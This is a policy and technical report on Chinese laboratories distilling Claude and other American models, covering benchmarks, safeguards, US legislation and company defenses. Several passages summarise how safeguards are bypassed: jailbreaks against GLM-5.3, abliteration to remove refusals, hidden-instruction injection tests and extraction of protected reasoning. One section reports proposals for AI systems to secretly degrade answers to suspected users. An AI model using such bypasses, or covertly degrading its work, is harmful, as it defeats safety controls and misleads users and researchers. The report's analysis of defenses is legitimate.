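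Anthropic also has a business reason to refuse these customers, who are trying to build cheaper competitors to Claude. Giving up a few million dollars in sales could be a good investment if it delays a rival that would take much more business. The return depends on how much those rivals gain from Claude's data.

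## How much Chinese models owe to distillation

In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that distillation takes a fraction of the time and money needed to develop such abilities independently. It also predicted that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By October, Anthropic was saying that this had happened, with Zhipu as its example.

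How much a model gained from distilling Claude and how dangerous it is need separate evidence, because a model could be easy to misuse or well protected regardless of how much it gained.

### What the harvested data could buy

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, estimated how much training text the February campaigns could have produced. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, was trained on 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. The two companies therefore collected enough text to improve a model's post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to do useful work.

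The number of tokens per exchange is the weakest part of this estimate. In a long programming session, many of Claude's replies only open a file or run a command. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 33 billion, which is still more than Olmo 3's set.

At the current price of Opus 5.5, 150 to 400 billion output tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million. A proxy network with the usual discount of 70% to 90% would charge $300,000 to $2.4 million. So Anthropic is right that the data is cheap. But the distiller also has to pay for reinforcement learning and for pretraining, which usually takes many trillions of tokens for a leading model. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, is expensive to build even with cheap transcripts.

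Lambert suggests that Chinese laboratories distill mainly because they are short of chips. They have more money than they can spend on computing power, and an API lets them pay for text produced on someone else's chips. The Olmo 3 team used millions of hours of AI chip time to produce its own training text. For a laboratory short of chips, opening accounts under false names is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of them.

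Even so, Lambert would not call distillation a crucial factor in these laboratories' post-training. To him, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges looked like a small team's experiment, with a negligible effect on its next model. He made that judgment in February, before Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba probably used some of the exchanges to clean data or grade answers, as Zhipu did, but a laboratory doesn't send that many requests unless it finds the replies useful.

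*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before strongly restricting it. Distillation might advance leading models, mostly help smaller ones, or do little more than let a laboratory check its own results. Sokhansanj points to DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges of the three laboratories accused in February but makes some of China's most powerful models.

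Two months after that article, Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in only 14 days of July. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because DeepSeek had released its V4 Pro model before most of that data could have contributed to it. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's counts cover only Claude, and only the traffic it detected. DeepSeek could also have distilled other models, as OpenAI has accused it of doing.

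Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, study the question. It could test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether safeguards survive it. It could also test whether existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, would work as well as Claude for distillation, in which case blocking access to Claude would achieve little.

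### What a student learns from a teacher's text

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 contains one of the clearest comparisons between distillation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the other went through large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. On AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, the distilled copy scored 72.6% and the other 47.0%. R1 scored 79.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the distilled copy scored 57.2% and the other 40.2%.

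A model of that size therefore gained more from distillation than from extensive reinforcement learning of its own. Kimi K3 is almost a hundred times as large and much closer in ability to any model it could learn from, so it probably gains less from distillation. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Student models readily copy the form of a teacher's text, including its faults. In the web-agent experiments, students trained on shortened reasoning learned to stop partway through their own reasoning. Students can also copy good habits from a record of a programming session, such as when Claude reads a file before changing it, which tool it chooses and how it reacts to a failed test. In February, Lambert considered Claude Opus 4.6 an especially valuable teacher for this kind of work because no other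 model quite matched it. Distillation helps most when a laboratory hasn't yet built its own training methods for the skill.

Distillation is a poor substitute for what the student should have learned in pretraining. In the 2026 experiments with math problems, on the harder test, a small Qwen student gained far more from full reasoning than a Llama student twice its size, so what a student already knew probably mattered more than its size. A student also can't learn much about subjects the transcripts don't cover. For example, a million programming sessions would teach it very little of what Claude knows about chemistry.

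Test results for finished models are harder to interpret. In July 2026, CAISI compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with American models. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
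|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (math) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 got 86% of Opus 4.8's score on the public software test but only 69% on the private one. This gap would appear if GLM-5.2 had learned to imitate Claude on familiar kinds of problems and coped less well with unfamiliar ones, but also if its developer had tuned it to well-known tests without any help from Claude. Lambert says Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

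GLM-5.2 was also weakest in software and hacking, two of the areas where distillers have used Claude most. Distillers seek skills their own models lack. They have little reason to use Claude for competition math, for example, because many models are already good at it. The subjects of their requests therefore show which skills they wanted, but not how well their models learned them.

Similar scores don't prove copying either, because two companies that train on similar material for similar tasks can get similar results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models and suggested it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 was clearly worse at hacking than both of those models.

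### The laboratories' own work

Chinese developers give reasons other than distillation for their progress. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's progress to reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. To do this at that scale, Moonshot reworked its training software, the test environments in which the model trains, and the system that schedules the model's attempts. The score on the company's internal test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

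Zhipu similarly said that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

These statements are believable, but they don't rule out a large contribution from Claude, because harvested data is used in post-training. Even reinforcement learning can use tasks and scores from Claude. According to Anthropic, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on its own hacking challenges combined with solutions and grades from American models. Zhipu's engineering and the American models' output both went into the same training run, so it makes little sense to credit the result to only one of them.

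Measuring Claude's share would require training the same base model twice with the same amount of computing power, once with the harvested data and once without. A Chinese laboratory could do this but has no reason to publish the result. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8 came close, but the reported scores don't include a student model trained without a teacher. The available evidence supports a real benefit, probably largest in programming and tool use and for laboratories that start further behind, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage. The phrase "in significant part" goes beyond what Anthropic has shown for any particular leading model.

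### Safeguards in Chinese open-weight models

A distilled model will probably lack its teacher's safeguards. Claude rarely refuses requests in ordinary programming transcripts, and a distiller that wants working code will discard any refusals it finds. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own servers and are never part of the transcripts. The distilled model's developer has to build safeguards separately, and their quality can vary.

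CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks in which testers asked it to build working exploits without stating a harmful purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI also tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked.

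Zhipu released GLM-5.3 more carefully. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work.

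In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran the tests in simulated conditions on a model from a competitor it accuses of copying, so an independent repeat would be useful. Evidence that the model can do harm also comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI, an American research group, reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

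Screening and monitoring also apply only to people who use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but users can remove that training with methods such as abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that produces refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

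Any model whose weights are published has this weakness, whether or not it was distilled. An American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo has it too, even if its developer never used Claude's outputs. Distillation makes the problem worse only if it brings dangerous abilities to open-weight models sooner. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the delay before open-weight models gain those abilities as time for defenders to prepare. In its narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well in June as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February, so defenders had about four months.

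### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at cyberattacks before publishing the weights. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's own test measures how often a model can exploit real flaws in software.

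| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user can't restore the missing skill just by suppressing refusals. A user could still train the downloaded model on attack material, but that takes data and effort.

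The effect was modest, however. The extra post-training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The released model is still more than twice as successful as K3. Skill at hacking depends heavily on general skill at programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American and British institutes found in July that K3 couldn't run arbitrary code, the most serious result, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on an average of 20. CAISI called that evaluation preliminary, and K3.1 Pro's results on Moonshot's test suggest that it may already be out of date.

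Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of harvesting Claude on a large scale, gave up some of K3.1 Pro's performance to make the model less dangerous, so distillers don't always release whatever they have built. Anthropic says distilled models lack safeguards in proportion to their abilities. That description fits GLM-5.3 better, though Zhipu did try to add some safeguards.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

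In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka then measured the lag as the number of days between the closed model's release and the release of the open-weight model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
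|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

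The measured lag depends on the test. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing firm's other measure, the Intelligence Index, when it first went on sale. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it above Fable 5.1 and below only Opus 5.5. On that index, the lag when the weights came out was 43 days instead of 64. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

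If this gap grows in 2027, that would not by itself show that Anthropic's safeguards worked, because the gap changes for many other reasons. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month in which neither it nor Fable 5.1 changed. The lags at release in the table range from 64 to 175 days, so release timing alone could explain even a two-month change.

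Laboratories also release a model some time after harvesting the data it learns from. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro 11 days after Anthropic announced its results, so any Claude transcripts used to train it probably predate the newest safeguards, and the model's short lag is not evidence that those safeguards failed. Laboratories can keep using stored transcripts for months and can collect new ones from other companies' models.

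Chinese and American companies keep changing how they train their models. Moonshot could narrow the gap with even more reinforcement learning, while American companies could widen it with more computing power or by training on feedback from their many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will have an advantage in training on user feedback.

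Comparing skills would be more informative than measuring the overall gap. If losing access to Claude's reasoning hurts distillers, their models should fall behind most in the work they harvested it for, such as long programming tasks, and less in competition math. American open-weight models could provide a second comparison, since Anthropic hasn't accused their developers of distillation. If Chinese models fell behind in programming while Ergo's successors did not, the safeguards would be a plausible cause, but so would a shortage of chips in China.

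## How governments and other AI companies have responded

China is short of chips partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that these controls had left China far behind in computing power and that the gap was growing.

### Distillation and chip controls

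Anthropic has long supported the chip controls, and in February it argued that distillation undermines them. They are meant to preserve an American lead by limiting how much computing Chinese laboratories can put into training, but a laboratory that trains on Claude's outputs gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's computing without owning the chips. People who don't know about the harvesting then see fast progress in China and conclude that the controls have failed. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit both distillation and ordinary training. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter controls in July.

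A Chinese laboratory needs hardly any chips to collect Claude's replies, but it does need them to train the student model, so the claim that distillation takes advanced chips is only partly right. Chip controls limit what a laboratory can do with the data more than how much it can harvest. If laboratories distill because they are short of chips, as Lambert suggests, tighter controls could make them want Claude's outputs more.

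Anthropic's argument is also hard to test, because Chinese models falling behind would suggest that the controls are working, while their catching up could be attributed to distillation. Testing it would require measuring how much a leading Chinese model gained from the harvested data.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in chip controls. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so it loses no customers there from the controls, and they slow down companies that compete with it elsewhere. Sokhansanj warns against measures that favor AI companies' commercial interests over the public's. But some organizations that don't sell models agree with Anthropic about chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy institute's memo, urges the White House to address the link between distillation and access to chips.

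### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum called NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accuses foreign groups, mainly in China, of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models, as quoted by Asia Times. According to The Next Web, the memorandum commits the government to share intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies and to explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. IAPS wanted the memorandum to include specific accountability mechanisms. In June, President Trump signed a broader national security memorandum directing agencies to guard leading AI models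 and their data centers against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

Members of Congress have proposed several laws.

| Proposal | Main contents | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Assessments of extraction attacks, a public list of those responsible, and power to sanction them | House committee approved it on 22 April |
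| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Ban on federal use of AI models from "foreign entities of concern" | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defense bill | Ban on Defense Department use of many Chinese models and models derived from them | Senate committee had approved the bill by mid-October |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks | Announced on 22 October |

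Of these, only H.R. 8283 would punish distillers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill's list and sanctions. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) still urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The FIREWALL Act and Section 1651 would reduce the market for Chinese models but would not make it harder to harvest data from Claude. Zhou (2026) describes both in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The FIREWALL Act also covers software built on a restricted model, so an American company that built its product on Kimi could lose its federal customers. Section 1651 covers models substantially derived from restricted ones, including by distillation, so an American model distilled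 from Qwen could be off limits to the Pentagon. The House has passed its own version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), and the two chambers have to agree on a single text.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards against distillation by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, fears that China will stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5% to 10% as much, then overtake it when American investment falters. Epoch AI measured a shorter average gap of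 four months for open-weight models in 2026.

#### Accusations and sanctions

The US government has mostly made accusations so far. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in their September advisory. But Fable 5 went on general sale only 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Pretraining for such a large model almost certainly began much earlier, though Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in K3's training.

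Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, after the period they give. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain the inclusion of Claude 3.7 but not GPT-5.

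The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much the companies' models gained.

The Commerce Department could put distillers on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them with controlled goods without a licence. Zhou found that the department had not listed any company for distillation as of October. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, but still harvested Claude's outputs this summer. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation.

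Anthropic's success could also weaken the case for new laws. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defenses might reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

Beijing denied the accusations and by mid-September was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Sanctions could therefore harm American companies that have nothing to do with AI models.

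### What existing law covers

A distiller who breaks Anthropic's terms of service may be liable for breach of contract. But a contract usually binds only those who agreed to it, so a laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor may not have breached any contract with Anthropic. Even if a laboratory did agree to the terms, Anthropic would have to enforce a judgment in China.

Paying with stolen cards is fraud whatever the buyer does with Claude. However, the operator of a proxy network often opens and pays for the accounts, so to charge the laboratory, a prosecutor would probably have to show that it knew about the theft.

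The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may cover some distillation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law to cover people who enter off-limits parts of a computer system, but generally not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A distiller with an ordinary account therefore has a good defense.

The defense is weaker for a distiller who returns under a false name after a ban, because that looks more like bypassing an access control than breaking the terms of service. Sokhansanj compares it to *United States v. Cuomo*, where an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, also thinks large campaigns with fraudulent accounts probably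 violate the act, but notes that the United States often can't prosecute people in China.

#### Trade secrets and copyright

To claim a trade secret, a company must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. Claude's ordinary answers don't qualify easily, because anyone with an account can get them. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the closest precedent Sokhansanj discusses, an appeals court let a claim proceed against a competitor that had collected a huge number of life insurance quotes from a public website. But those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the case also involved copied software code.

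Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. Then in August, researchers showed that outsiders could recover encrypted reasoning, and in September, Anthropic described laboratories that had harvested Claude's reasoning. Encrypting the reasoning and blocking requests for it should help Anthropic show that it tried to keep the text secret. Anthropic would still have to prove a link between the stolen text and what a rival's model can do, which Maldonado considers technically difficult.

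Copyright offers less protection. American law requires a human author, so text Claude writes on its own has no copyright, though a person who contributes enough of the expression can have rights in the result. Distillation also doesn't copy Claude's software code. Sokhansanj opposes giving AI companies a new right in their models' outputs, because they could then control how other people use text that the companies didn't write.

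### Companies that trained on other people's work

American AI companies face many lawsuits from writers, artists and news organizations who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported the two companies' February complaints of data theft with the aside "yes, you read that right". Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models.

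In the copyright cases, the companies mainly argue that training is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The fair-use argument is awkward for a company that objects to distillation, because if learning from a novel is lawful, it's hard to see why learning from Claude's answers, which may have no copyright, should count as theft.

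A better answer for Anthropic would be that it objects to how distillers get access and what they release. It accepts distillation with permission, and it accuses the laboratories of using false accounts and releasing capable models with weak safeguards. The ruling on books similarly distinguished between learning from a text and how the company obtained it. This answer supports action against fraud, but not a general right to stop others from learning from a model.

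### Researchers and broad rules

Maldonado warns that a badly written law aimed at distillers could criminalize ordinary academic benchmarking, in which researchers send a model thousands of questions and record its answers.

According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics of H.R. 8283 say it relies too much on whether someone broke a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could change who risks federal sanctions by revising its terms.

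Javaheri and colleagues, for example, tested defenses with some of the methods distillers use, and a definition based only on terms of service might not distinguish their study from an attack. The government would probably leave such a team alone, but a university lawyer might advise against the experiment.

The critics want the bill to apply only to those who commit both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list. Requiring account fraud would exempt most researchers, but it could also exempt a laboratory that only buys transcripts.

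Companies' own countermeasures can interfere with research too. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspected a researcher, that researcher could unknowingly publish false benchmark results.

In June, Anthropic announced something similar for Fable 5. In the announcement, quoted by Willison, it said it would enforce its ban on developing competing models with hidden safeguards that would make Claude less effective. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's current documentation lists a visible refusal for such requests. Distillers who see a refusal know to try something else, which is why companies are tempted to hide their countermeasures.

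### Defenses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI told US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an operation it first observed in early July. The operators manipulated the models into revealing protected reasoning, much as distillers do with Claude. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

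In a November post, OpenAI said it uses model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement against distillation. It bans whole networks of accounts at once, sometimes thousands or tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI also asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls. The post includes advice for other developers on building on its work.

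Google reported in February that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests in an attempt to copy it. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google hides its models' full reasoning.

Sharing information is legally risky for these companies because they compete, and they could face an antitrust complaint if they agreed on which customers to refuse. Sokhansanj proposes official guidance or a narrow exemption that would let them exchange evidence about fraudulent accounts. An existing exemption for cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

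### Whether distillers move to other models

In October, Anthropic urged other model developers, platforms and inference providers (companies that run AI models for customers) to build their own defenses. According to 许, it argued that distillers would otherwise turn to a less protected model.

In the earlier example, a piece of reasoning from Opus 5.5 cost about $2.04 when only 1% of attempts succeeded. If a distiller could get reasoning from another company's similar model for 10 cents, it would have little reason to keep paying Anthropic's price. One company's defenses would then protect its own model but do little to slow the distiller.

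Platforms and inference providers also matter because they handle other people's conversations. Martindale describes purchased conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. Platforms and providers can prevent the sale of transcripts stored on their servers, which a developer can't do.

The clearest evidence of a shift is that Zhipu switched from Claude Fable to another American laboratory's model when Fable's cyber safeguards interfered. The switch involved only one laboratory and one skill, and it happened before Anthropic announced its October results, but it does show that a distiller will accept a different teacher model.

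The automatic rerouting described in the September advisory could make such moves easy. The agencies also report that DeepSeek and Moonshot drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A laboratory with working access to all four can keep using the other three when one company improves its defenses.

There is much less evidence of a shift since Anthropic tightened its rules at the end of August. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted began in early July, so those rules can't have caused it. OpenAI banned accounts at a higher rate this summer, but better detection could explain that. A convincing test would be to check whether operators' requests to OpenAI or Google rose in the weeks after Anthropic blocked them. The companies already share some of the technical indicators needed for this, but none has published such a comparison.

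Even if every American company hid its models' reasoning, distillers could still learn from open-weight models. Anyone can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and read its full reasoning without opening an account. A laboratory trying to catch up with Moonshot could learn a lot from that model, but Moonshot itself needs a stronger one to learn from.
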